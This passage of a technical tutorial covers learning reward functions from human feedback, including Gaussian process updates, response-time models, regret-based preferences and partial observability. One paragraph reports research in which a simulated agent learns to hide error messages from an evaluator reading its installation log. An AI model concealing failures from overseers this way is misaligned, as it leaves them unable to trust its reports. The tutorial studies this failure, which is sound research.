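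If the person never makes a mistake, the same method gives 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. The foods are in the right order but evenly spaced, so the learner can't tell a large gap from a small one. It rates a cherry with a pear the same as an apple with corn, although the true totals are 1.0 and 0.9. The Gaussian questions avoid this because they compare mixtures of foods in all proportions, and the point at which a "no" becomes a "yes" shows how large the gaps are. Comparisons between varied clips also provide some of this information.

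Novoseller and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the Gaussian case. They tested their method in three small simulated worlds, with 100 runs for each setting, and most of the simulated people followed a logistic curve. The version that used linear regression therefore had the wrong link, yet the method clearly beat an earlier preference-based algorithm and was competitive with a learner that saw the true rewards. In one world, where the agent must swim up a river and ignore a small reward nearby, most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with almost perfect ones, because the noise helped them escape the poor policy. Since all the people were simulated, the results bear on how much a wrong link hurts performance, not on which link real people follow.

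### Adding response times

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they don't. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times along with choices to recover the size of a difference in reward, without assuming a linear link.

The method rests on a model from psychology, the *drift-diffusion model*. While a person thinks, evidence for one option or the other builds up in a random walk that drifts at a rate equal to d. They choose the first option when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and the second when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a high barrier, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the model implies that

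average choice = tanh(ad), and average decision time = (a/d) · tanh(ad),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. (When d is 0 the average time is a².) Dividing the choice by the time cancels the curve:

average choice / average decision time = d/a.

The ratio is proportional to the difference in reward, however large the difference. With a = 1, the model's probability of choosing the first option follows the logistic curve from the earlier table, and the values are as follows, in arbitrary units of time.

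| True difference d | Average choice | Average decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.291 | 0.971 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.830 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.905 | 0.603 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.332 | 3 |

Between d = 1.5 and d = 3 the average choice barely changes, but the decision time falls by almost half. Response times therefore help the learner most when choices are least informative. The paper's example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices are nearly all the same, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

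The learner doesn't need to know the barrier a. If a is the same for every question, it only rescales the rewards and doesn't change their direction. But the ratio divides the average choice by the average decision time, so the person should answer each question several times. Dividing a single choice by a single decision time overestimates the difference on average, because very fast decisions produce very large ratios.

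The first test of the method used 100 random artificial problems for each combination of settings and simulated each problem 100 times. After 50 questions, the learner selected the option it estimated to be best. The version with decision times was right more often than versions that used choices alone, particularly when preferences were strong. When preferences were weak, the times helped little but did not reduce accuracy.

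A second test used three existing datasets of human choices and response times. The researchers fitted the model to each participant and then simulated 300 learning runs for each setting. Each run had a fixed amount of time instead of a fixed number of questions, so difficult comparisons used more of it. Again, adding decision times consistently reduced the error rate. Two other ways of undoing the curve performed less consistently. Both apply the inverse logistic function to the proportion of choices, and that inverse is infinite when somebody gives the same answer every time.

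Real response times also include the time it takes to read the question, which the model treats as a constant. If the learner doesn't subtract this time, quick decisions look slower than they were and large differences look smaller, though this made little difference to the error rate in these simulations. A more serious limitation is that the simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the tests show only how well the method works if the model is right. Real participants who get distracted for ten seconds before choosing will seem almost indifferent between the options, and the paper warns that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced studies, where attention varies.

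## Which kinds of feedback cannot be written as a weighted sum?

Single choices between an apple and an ear of corn average out to a difference in reward, provided people choose in the right way. Some other kinds of feedback don't average out to a weighted sum, however often the person repeats them. A simple test to identify them compares two people with different tastes and a third whose reward for every state is halfway between theirs. If the feedback is a weighted sum with fixed weights, the third person's average answer must be halfway between the other two people's average answers.

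### The best available behaviour

Suppose a person fetches the food themselves to show the robot what they want, and takes the cherry and the apple. If the learner assumes that they did as well as possible, it can conclude that policy A's return is at least as high as policy B's:

f_A · r ≥ f_B · r, and therefore r(apple) ≥ r(corn).

The demonstration doesn't show how much better the apple is. Every other route the person could have taken adds an inequality, but a wide range of reward functions satisfy them all. A reward of 0 for every state always satisfies them, because then all routes are equally good.

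Asking for a number doesn't solve the problem if the question is about the best behaviour. "How good is the best trip the robot could make?" has the answer

max(f_A · r, f_B · r) = r(cherry) + max(r(apple), r(corn)),

which is 1.5 with the earlier tastes. The weights are (1, 1, 0, 0) if the apple is better and (1, 0, 1, 0) if the corn is, and the learner doesn't yet know which.

This answer fails the halfway test. A second person who values the apple at 0.2 and the corn at 0.8, and likes cherries as much as the first person does, would answer 1.7, so halfway between the two answers is 1.6. But a person whose values are halfway between theirs, with the apple at 0.4 and the corn at 0.55, would answer 1.45, which is lower than either of their answers. The maximum of several weighted sums behaves like a single weighted sum only while the same policy stays best.

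### Comparing clips by regret

People may have the best behaviour in mind even when the question is only about two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare clips by their *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes and later rewards count in full,

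regret = V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end)),

where V*(s) is the return that the best policy would collect from state s onwards.

In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each last two steps, so both have a summed reward of −2. In one clip the agent walks towards the goal, and its regret is 0. In the other it walks away, wasting two steps and needing two more to get back, so its regret is 4. Someone who only added up the rewards would have no preference, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers prefer the first clip.

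The same thing can happen with the food. In one clip, the robot steps onto an empty square from which it can reach either the apple or the corn. In another, it starts from the same place but steps onto an empty square from which it can reach only the pear. Neither clip contains any food, so both have a summed reward of 0. Their regrets differ by max(r(apple), r(corn)) − r(pear) = 0.5. This expression isn't a weighted sum of rewards because it contains a maximum.

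The maximum disappears if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the trip, because V*(start) cancels and V*(end) is 0, leaving only the difference in summed reward. Where outcomes are certain, researchers can avoid the problem by showing whole trips from a common starting point, although these take longer to watch.

Knox and colleagues tested their proposal on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who first learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars, with 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and usually −1 or −2 for a move. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

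The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate each clip's summed reward and regret and check which predicted people's choices better. On a standard measure of prediction error, where lower is better, regret scored 0.57, summed reward 0.62 and a coin toss 0.69. The regret model gave a probability of roughly 57% to the answers people chose, and the summed-reward model 54%. The advantage is small, and both models leave a lot unexplained. A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed (rank correlation about 0.3), so they weren't only adding up rewards.

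With batches of about 20 to 90 preferences, a learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy more often than one that assumed summed reward. With about 180 or more, both always found one. However, Knox and colleagues had added some pairs to help the summed-reward learner. Without those pairs, it did worse than driving at random.

The regret learner had to approximate V*. It took a smoothed maximum over the returns of a fixed set of policies, where each return is a weighted sum of rewards. This can work well, but the exact formula for linear reward queries no longer applies.

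*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns each action's advantage under the best policy. This advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others. For a robot standing at the cherry, the step to the apple gets 0 and the step to the corn gets −0.3. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards still chooses the best policy, which may explain why the usual assumption of summed reward works so well in practice. But if a small error gives a loop of steps a total slightly above 0, the robot may repeat the loop forever instead of finishing its task.

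The numbers also depend on the layout. If someone replaces the apple with the pear, the corn becomes the best choice and its number rises from −0.3 to 0, even though the person's liking for corn hasn't changed. So, unlike rewards, these numbers don't carry over to new environments.

People can care about where a clip ends without knowing the best policy. *SP3O* describes a model between summed reward and regret, in which viewers extrapolate from what they have seen. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people take the summed reward and add their own estimate, V, of what will follow the last state. If a person gave this total as a number, it would be a weighted sum of two sets of unknowns, the rewards and the person's estimates. A learner could keep the exact formula by estimating both, but it would then have up to twice as many unknowns.

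Researchers can also try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to do this. When people saw each clip's summed reward or regret, their choices closely followed the quantity shown. Displaying these quantities only works if the researcher already knows the rewards. Training people to use one of the two quantities was also effective, but when a follow-up asked them to apply the training to a new task, their choices no longer conformed to one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

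### Rewards that depend on what happened earlier

Suppose a robot gets nothing for picking up a key alone or reaching a locked door alone, but reaching the door with the key is worth 1. If the only states are "at the key" and "at the door", the first two facts give both states a reward of 0, so a clip that contains both should also be worth 0. No choice of state rewards fits all three answers. A learner that fits them by least squares will give each state a reward of 1/3 and predict 2/3 for the two together. Asking the same questions again won't help, because the error comes from how the learner describes the states.

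The remedy is to treat different histories as different states, as with the apple that is less welcome after a cherry. "At the door with the key" can have a reward of 1 and "at the door without the key" a reward of 0. But the number of states grows quickly. A grid of 100 squares has 200 states if each state also records whether the robot has the key, and 102,400 if it records this for ten separate items. The learner has to estimate each state's reward separately unless it assumes that similar states have similar rewards.

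Non-Markovian rewards, which depend on more than the present state and action, are common. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. In the treasure hunt in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020), an agent receives 10 for obtaining a map, then 70 for hiring a guide, 95 for collecting the treasure and 180 for going to a jeweller. If it goes straight from the map to the jeweller, it gets nothing there.

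The agent rarely needs to remember its whole history. Rens and colleagues use a *reward machine*, a small diagram of the stages of a task with rules for moving between them. Each combination of a location and a stage becomes a state with its own reward, so a machine with five stages multiplies the number of states by five at most. This also works when rewards are random. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) describes an office robot whose coffee is too weak 10% of the time. Delivering weak coffee earns 0 instead of 1, so the average reward for arriving at the office with coffee is 0.9.

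Someone still has to find out which parts of the history matter. Rens and colleagues have the agent learn the reward machine by trying sequences of events and recording the rewards the environment supplies. With linear reward queries, a person would have to supply those rewards. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), Early, Bewley and colleagues instead train models on ratings of whole trajectories, without assuming that the evaluator judges each step independently. They report that these models reconstruct the rewards accurately on a range of tasks.

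Even yes-or-no answers can show that the states leave something out. Suppose a robot takes one sock from each of two drawers, and the person wants a matching pair. After a red sock from the first drawer, they prefer red from the second, so r(red) must be higher than r(blue) for the second drawer. After a blue sock they prefer blue, so r(blue) must be higher than r(red). No rewards satisfy both conditions unless the state includes the first sock's color. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist for each of three ways of specifying what an agent should do, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a suitable reward function exists.

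### Weights that the learner doesn't know

The learner can sometimes discover hidden weights. Suppose a person counts the end of every clip double. They answer 0.6 for a clip with an apple followed by an empty square, and 1.2 when the order is reversed. A learner that asks both questions can work out the double weight and account for it, which makes the answers linear again. But if the person gives double weight to apples wherever they appear, every answer fits an apple reward of 1.2 instead of 0.6, so no further question of this type will reveal the mistake.

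The weights may even depend on the rewards. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) proposes that people divide a limited amount of attention among the rewards in a sequence, and that larger rewards attract more attention and so count for more. In an extreme version, each reward's share of attention equals its share of the total reward. The cherry and the apple then get shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the person's answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. The cherry and the pear get shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The person scores the worse pair higher because the pear draws little attention away from the cherry. A learner can't correct for these weights in advance, because they depend on rewards it has yet to learn.

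Delay can also make the weights uncertain. If somebody presses a button while the robot is moving, each press may reflect several recent steps in unknown proportions. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) studies a similar problem with rewards from the environment, where each reward arrives in delayed parts and the agent sees only a combined total.

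Often the person simply can't see everything that happened. Suppose they watch the robot take the cherry and disappear behind a wall. They think that there is a 70% chance that it went on to the apple and a 30% chance that it went to the corn. If they report the expected total, they will answer

0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.41.

This is still a weighted sum, with weights (1, 0.7, 0.3, 0). The learner can use it if the person's beliefs are known.

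Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this in general form. Let Γ be a matrix with one row for each possible trajectory, listing how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted if necessary. The returns of all trajectories are then Γr. Let B be a *belief matrix* with one row for each thing the person might see, listing the probabilities they give to the trajectories that could lie behind it. Their expected returns are

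BΓr,

so the weight vector for each observation is a row of BΓ. In the example, the two possible trajectories have the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) in Γ, and the person's row in B is (0.7, 0.3). Multiplying them gives (1, 0.7, 0.3, 0), as before. (Lang and colleagues' simulated people choose between options instead of reporting numbers, so in their work the weighted sums go into a logistic curve.)

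If the robot really went to the corn, a learner that ignores the wall will record the answer of 1.41 with the weights (1, 0, 1, 0). If it already knows the cherry's reward, it will conclude that the corn is worth 0.51 instead of 0.3. An agent that acts on such a model tries to make its behaviour look good to the person. Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is the best by this standard but not by the true rewards, then compared with a truly best policy it either makes the person overestimate its results more, or sacrifices real reward to stop them from underestimating its results, or both. One of their simulated agents installs software while an evaluator reads the log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough when the log shows no errors, the agent learns to hide its error messages.

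Knowing B prevents the learner from using the wrong weights, but the answers may still not determine the rewards. If the wall always hides the final step, every question contains the apple and the corn in the proportion 0.7 to 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from the apple's reward and adding 0.7 to the corn's leaves every answer unchanged, because 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. But the apple would then be worth 0.3 and the corn 1.0, which makes policy B the best, so the learner can't tell which policy to follow, however many answers it collects.

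Lang and colleagues compared learning with and without the belief matrix B in four simulated settings. The learner found the best policy in three settings with B and in none without it, although the researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck because the answers had left a gap of this kind. They also prove that when there are no gaps, small errors in B cause only small errors in the estimated returns. The harder problem is determining B, because people's beliefs differ and, in a complicated environment, nobody has a belief about every detail of the state.

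### Corrections, instructions and reasons

Much of what people tell or show a robot isn't an amount of reward. Someone who pushes the robot's arm away from a vase gives it a direction and a distance, but a ten-centimetre push doesn't mean ten units of reward, or twice as much reward as a five-centimetre push. Switching the robot off shows that stopping seemed better to the person than letting it continue, but not how much better.

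Instructions in words are also hard to interpret, because many different behaviours can satisfy them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. To interpret the instruction, the learner has to consider what else the person might have said.

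Some remarks about which features matter can be written as weighted sums, and others cannot. "Colour doesn't matter" means that a red apple and a green apple have the same reward if they are alike in every other way. This is a linear reward query with weights 1 and −1 and a noiseless answer of 0. The same is true of every other pair of states that differ only in colour, so one remark can supply many exact answers. But "sweetness matters" only rules out reward functions that ignore sweetness, without specifying how large its effect is or whether it is good or bad. A learner with a Gaussian process could still use this remark to decide which states to treat as similar, since the model needs that assumption before it receives any answers.

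### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues describe most of this feedback in the same way. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody has listed them, and they assume that the person tends to choose options with a high reward. The learner needs to know the options and what each one means for the robot's behaviour. With an off switch, the person can press it, which stands for the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, or leave it alone, which stands for the one in which it carries on.

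If option c leads to behaviour with an expected return of G(c), the person chooses it with probability

P(c) = exp(βG(c)) / Σ exp(βG(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how reliably the person picks the best. Jeon and colleagues call this *reward-rational choice*. Suppose that a person demonstrating a trip chooses between policies A and B, with returns of 1.5 and 1.2. They show the robot policy A 57% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 10. As β grows without limit they always show the better policy, and the formula turns into the inequality at the start of this section. With two options, it is the logistic curve used for comparisons.

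When rewards belong to states, G(c) in this formula is the weighted sum f · r. But Jeon and colleagues define the reward on whole trajectories, so their formula can also handle the key and the door without adding states. Lang and colleagues' model of a person with a limited view is another special case of the formula.

Other examples include demonstrations, physical corrections, instructions, and a designer's own attempt at a reward function, which the learner trusts only in the training environments. The state in which the robot finds a room is also an example. If a carpet lies across the shortest way to a door and shows no sign of wear, the people who live there have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should do the same. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the rewards, the learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities.

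This wider coverage makes the calculation harder. Suppose the learner's belief about the difference in reward between the apple and the corn is a bell curve centred on 0. A numerical answer with Gaussian noise turns this into a narrower bell curve, which the learner can describe with just a new mean and variance. If a person who never makes mistakes chooses the apple over the corn, the learner rules out every value below 0 and keeps only the upper half of the curve. A less reliable person's choice gives a lopsided curve, and the next choice distorts it further.

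The sum over the options can also have an enormous number of terms. If a robot can move in four directions and a demonstration lasts 40 steps, there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of moves. Jeon and colleagues describe exact inference as often intractable, and most methods either approximate the sum or look only for the most likely reward function.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. If they took the corn because they hadn't noticed the apple, a learner that counts the apple among the options will conclude that they prefer corn. This error can't happen with a linear reward query, because the query specifies the states.

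Reward-rational choice doesn't include every linear reward query. Numerical ratings aren't among Jeon and colleagues' examples, and it is hard to say which robot behaviour an answer of "0.6" would represent. But a learner can use both choices and numerical answers by multiplying the probabilities of the choices by the Gaussian probabilities of the numerical answers. It could process all the numerical answers first with the exact formula, then approximate only for the choices.

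## How does an answer change the learner's estimate of the rewards?

The exact formula for numerical answers starts with a bell curve for each state, which describes the learner's belief about that state's reward before it asks any questions. If the curve for the apple has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the learner assigns a 95% probability to the reward being between about −2 and 2. An answer shifts the curve and narrows it. It can also shift the curves of states that the question didn't mention. To update those, the learner needs some prior idea of which rewards are related.

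### The kernel

A Gaussian process gives every state a mean and every pair of states a *covariance*. If two rewards have a positive covariance and one turns out higher than expected, the learner should raise its estimate of the other. If the covariance is zero, learning one reward should not change its estimate of the other. The *kernel*, k(s, s′), is the function that gives the covariances before any answers arrive, and k(s, s) is the variance of the reward at s. Lindner and colleagues start with a mean of 0 everywhere, so the kernel contains all the learner's prior assumptions about how rewards vary.

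Their grid worlds have 100 squares and 20 objects, two of each of ten types. The kernel is 1 for two squares with the same type of object and 0 for two squares with different types. One answer about an apple therefore applies equally to the other apple and has no effect on the estimate for corn. In two other test worlds, where the states lie along paths, the kernel falls with the distance D between them:

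k(s, s′) = v · exp(−D²/(2ℓ²)).

Here v is the prior variance and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly the correlation between two rewards falls with distance. With their choice of ℓ = 3, the correlation is 0.95 at a distance of 1, 0.61 at a distance of 3 and 0.01 at a distance of 9.

Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) recommend this kind of model in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, partly because the learner doesn't have to assume a particular formula, such as a weighted sum of features. The kernel only specifies how smooth or structured the function is likely to be, and researchers can also define kernels on images or graphs.

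### Why the belief stays Gaussian

Lindner and colleagues' proof that a linear reward query turns one Gaussian process into another uses two standard facts. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian. And if we learn the value of one of several jointly Gaussian quantities, the others remain jointly Gaussian. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Pick any finite set of states and add the states in the query. The learner's belief is a Gaussian process, so the rewards of all these states are jointly Gaussian.
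2. The answer is a weighted sum of some of these rewards plus independent Gaussian noise. The answer and the rewards are therefore jointly Gaussian too.
3. The person replies, which fixes the value of the answer. The rewards remain jointly Gaussian.
4. This holds for every finite set of states, which is the definition of a Gaussian process.

The second step fails for a question such as "How good is the best trip the robot could make?", because the larger of two Gaussian quantities is not generally Gaussian.

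*Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression Generalizes Linear PDE Solvers* (2022) proves the result for any finite number of linear measurements of a function, which can be integrals as well as sums over separate states. When a robot moves continuously, its total reward is an integral over time, so a person could rate its trip without anyone dividing it into steps. *Probabilistic modelling and reconstruction of strain* (2018) gives an example in which the learner estimates a wavy curve from one value, one slope and two integrals. It also points out that the inference works in both directions, so a learner can use its belief about the rewards to predict an answer.

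### The update

With finitely many states, let μ be the vector of current means and K the matrix of current covariances. The person answers y to a query with weights c and noise variance σ². The new means and covariances are

μ_new = μ + Kc · (y − c · μ) / (c · Kc + σ²),

K_new = K − (Kc)(Kc)ᵀ / (c · Kc + σ²).

Each part has a simple meaning:

- c · μ is the answer the learner expected, so y − c · μ is the surprise.
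- Kc lists the covariance of each state's reward with the answer. States with a zero in this list keep their old estimates.
- c · Kc is the part of the answer's variance that comes from not knowing the rewards, and σ² is the part that comes from the person's errors. If σ² is much the larger, the learner hardly moves.
- (Kc)(Kc)ᵀ is a matrix whose entry for two states is the product of their entries in Kc.

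The answer y appears in the first formula but not in the second. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains this geometrically for direct observations of a function. The part of each reward that the observations can't predict is independent of them, so their values don't affect how uncertain it is.

### Two answers worked by hand

Suppose the learner starts with independent priors on the rewards of the apple and the corn, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The learner first asks how good the two are together, and the person answers 0.9.

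The weights are (1, 1). K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so Kc = (1, 1) and c · Kc = 2. Adding the noise gives 3. The learner expected an answer of 0, so the surprise is 0.9, and each mean rises by 0.9/3 = 0.3. Every entry of K falls by 1/3, which leaves variances of 2/3 and a covariance of −1/3. The covariance is negative because the learner now has a rough idea of the total, so if the apple is worth more than expected, the corn is probably worth less.

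The variance of the difference between the two rewards is 2/3 + 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 2, the same as before the answer, so the answer gives the learner no information about which food is better.

The robot then asks how much better the apple is than the corn, and the person answers 0.3. The weights are (1, −1), so Kc = (1, −1) and the denominator is again 3. The learner expected 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the apple's mean rises by 0.3/3 = 0.1 and the corn's falls by 0.1.

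| | Before | After the sum (0.9) | After the difference (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means for apple and corn | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Variance of each | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Covariance | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Variance of the sum | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Variance of the difference | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |

Both answers were accurate, but the final estimates are only two thirds of the true rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, because the learner assumed the answers were noisy and gave some weight to its prior mean of 0. If it had assumed a noise variance of 0.01, the same answers would have given estimates of 0.597 and 0.299.

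Neither question involved the pear, so its estimate stays at 0 if its reward has no covariance with the others. Suppose instead that the kernel gives the apple and the pear a covariance of 0.5, and that the robot asks only how good the apple is. With a noise variance of 1, an answer of 0.6 raises the apple's estimate to 0.3 and the pear's to 0.15. The pear's variance falls only from 1 to 0.875, because the answer is weak evidence about the pear.

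### When rewards are linear in features

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s) = θ · φ(s), the learner can keep a belief about θ instead of about every state. Give each entry of θ an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/α. This is the same as using the kernel k(s, s′) = φ(s) · φ(s′)/α. A query's features φ(q) are the weighted sum of its states' features, and the update becomes Bayesian linear regression. After any number of answers, the covariance of θ is

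K_θ = (αI + (1/σ²) Σ φ(q)φ(q)ᵀ)⁻¹,

and its mean is K_θ · (1/σ²) Σ φ(q)y, where both sums run over the answered queries. As α approaches zero the prior becomes very wide, and the mean approaches the ordinary least-squares estimate (provided the questions cover all the features).

If sweetness is the only feature, with 4 for the apple and 2 for the corn, the question about both together has a sweetness of 4 + 2 = 6. With a very wide prior, the answer of 0.9 gives θ = 0.9/6 = 0.15, so the learner estimates a reward of 0.6 for the apple and 0.3 for the corn. Unlike the earlier learner, this one can tell from the same answer which food is better, but only because it assumes that rewards depend on sweetness alone.

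The matrix K_θ has one row per feature, regardless of the number of states. In the swimming-robot experiment of Lindner and colleagues, the robot moves along a corridor of 13 cells, and its state can vary continuously. The reward model has three features per cell, so K_θ is a 39-by-39 matrix.

### Answers that need approximation

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, also use a Gaussian process but learn from choices between two trajectories. They assume that a person picks trajectory A over trajectory B with probability

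P = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where R is the reward of a whole trajectory and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number falls below x. This is the *probit* model. It describes a person who judges each trajectory with an independent Gaussian error of variance σ² and picks the one that seems better.

After choices of this kind, the learner's belief is lopsided and no longer a Gaussian process. Bıyık and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian process, using the *Laplace approximation*. The learner finds the peak of the true belief, uses it as the mean, and chooses the covariance so that the Gaussian has the same curvature at the peak. This covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where W measures how sharply the probability of the answers curves at the peak. For a linear reward query, W is ccᵀ/σ² everywhere, and the Laplace approximation gives the exact update. For a probit choice, W depends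 on where the peak is and which option the person chose.

The Laplace approximation is less accurate when the person is more reliable. Under the independent priors for the apple and the corn, the difference in reward has mean 0 and variance 2. If the person picks the apple and σ is 1, the exact belief about the difference has mean 0.80 and variance 1.36, while the approximation gives 0.72 and 1.32. If the person is more reliable, with σ at 0.1, the exact mean is 1.12 but the approximation gives 0.34. A reliable person's choice rules out nearly all negative differences, which leaves the peak of the belief just above zero and most of the probability well to the right of it. The approximation uses the peak as its mean, so its estimate is too low.

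The main alternative to the Laplace approximation, *expectation propagation*, fits a Gaussian to each answer's contribution in turn. With a single answer, it gets the mean and variance right but not the lopsided shape. Bıyık and colleagues describe it as more accurate, but chose Laplace because it is faster.

Published comparisons show similar errors. In a one-dimensional example in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), the Laplace approximation heavily underestimates both the mean and the range of plausible values at one of the points examined. In *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020), neither Laplace nor expectation propagation matches the exact belief in an example with 45 comparisons among 25 points. Both papers promote drawing samples from the exact belief, a *skew Gaussian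 process*, instead, which was a reason to pick examples where the approximations do badly. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the sampling as efficient, but Laplace remains in use, for example in *DT-PBO* (2025), a method for finding a person's favourite option from comparisons.

In their neural-network version, Lindner and colleagues train a network with two layers of 64 units, then freeze everything except the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the 64 features the network has learned. This leaves a logistic regression with 64 unknown weights. They use the Laplace approximation to represent the learner's belief about those weights as a Gaussian distribution. The learner can then calculate its uncertainty about returns much as it would with a Gaussian process.

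This shortcut ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network has never learned to distinguish apples from pears, the learner will be as sure about one as about the other. The learner gains less from a comparison when it can already predict the outcome. Under the logistic curve, a comparison adds p(1 − p) times a fixed matrix to W, where p is the predicted probability of one of the two choices. The factor is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.05 when the model is 95% sure of the outcome.

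### What exactness buys and costs

With the exact update, μ and K contain all the information about the rewards from the answers so far, so the learner can discard each answer after using it. The order of the questions doesn't affect the result, so asking about the apple and the corn in the opposite order gives the same final means, 0.4 and 0.2. With the Laplace approximation as Bıyık and colleagues use it, the learner has to keep all the answers and search for a new peak each time another arrives. Because K_new doesn't depend on y, a learner with linear reward queries can calculate how much a question will reduce its uncertainty before asking it, which makes it much easier to choose good questions.

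The update is exact only if its assumptions are true. With yes-or-no comparisons, treating the errors as Gaussian makes the calculation exact but the noise model approximate. The formula also gives extreme answers the same weight as any others. If somebody types 6 instead of 0.6 for the apple, and the noise variance is 0.01, the learner's estimate jumps to 5.94, with the same variance as after a sensible answer.

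There are two ways to organise the calculation, and their time and memory requirements grow differently. A learner that stores K for all the states does the same amount of work for each answer, but K has one entry for every pair of states. A grid of 100 squares needs 10,000 entries. The earlier grid with ten items to carry has 102,400 states, so it needs over 10 billion entries, or about 84 gigabytes at standard precision.

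The other way is to store only the answers and the covariances between them, which works even when there are infinitely many states. However, solving the equations from scratch for n answers takes work proportional to n³. Filling in the covariance matrix also takes time, because the covariance between the total rewards of two 40-step clips is a sum of 1,600 kernel values. Bıyık and colleagues' matrix has two rows per comparison, one for each trajectory, whereas a linear reward query for a difference needs only one row. The computation doesn't matter much for a few hundred answers, and few people would want to give many more.

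### When the kernel is wrong

Suppose the kernel treats apples and pears as the same type of object, with a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. The person rates the apple at 0.6 and the pear at 0.1. The learner takes these as two readings of a single number and estimates both rewards at 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The true values are each about 3.5 standard deviations away. More answers would make the learner more certain without correcting the estimates.

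The learner had enough information to detect the problem. After the first answer, it predicted about 0.59 for the pear, give or take 0.14, but the second answer was 0.1. The update for K doesn't depend on the size of this error, so the learner ends up exactly as confident as if both answers had been 0.35.

A kernel that merely overstates the similarity does much less harm. With a covariance of 0.9 instead of 1, the same two answers give estimates of 0.58 and 0.12. The opposite mistake, treating similar states as unrelated, mostly wastes questions. In the grid worlds, a learner that didn't know which objects shared a type would need to ask about all 20 objects instead of 10.

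Assuming that rewards are linear in the features is also a choice of kernel, and Bıyık and colleagues measured how much worse it can do than a more flexible one. Ten people taught a robot arm to play a version of mini-golf with eight targets, which each person had scored from 2 to 9. The two features were the speed and angle of the shot, which were all the robot could vary. A linear reward is highest at an extreme speed and angle, so it can't be highest for a target in the middle. After 15 well-chosen questions for each model, the Gaussian process with the more flexible kernel predicted 74% of people's choices on new pairs, and the linear model predicted 62%. People rated the resulting shots 6.9 out of 9 for the Gaussian process and 3.4 for the linear model. The study was small, and the task suited the flexible model. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned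 faster, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

Researchers often choose the kernel that makes the answers they received most probable. With linear reward queries, they can calculate this probability exactly. A kernel that treats the apple and the pear as unrelated makes the answers 0.6 and 0.1 about 64 times as probable as a kernel that treats them as identical, so these two answers are enough to reject the second kernel. Finer choices, such as the value of ℓ, require many more answers.

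## Why ask for weighted sums, and what do the answers leave unknown?

The exact update estimates every reward, but the agent only needs to know enough to choose a good policy. It chooses by comparing the policies' expected returns. An expected return G = f · r is a weighted sum of rewards, as is the answer to a linear reward query, so the agent can ask about expected returns directly.

### Asking for the difference between two policies

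The return of policy A minus the return of policy B is

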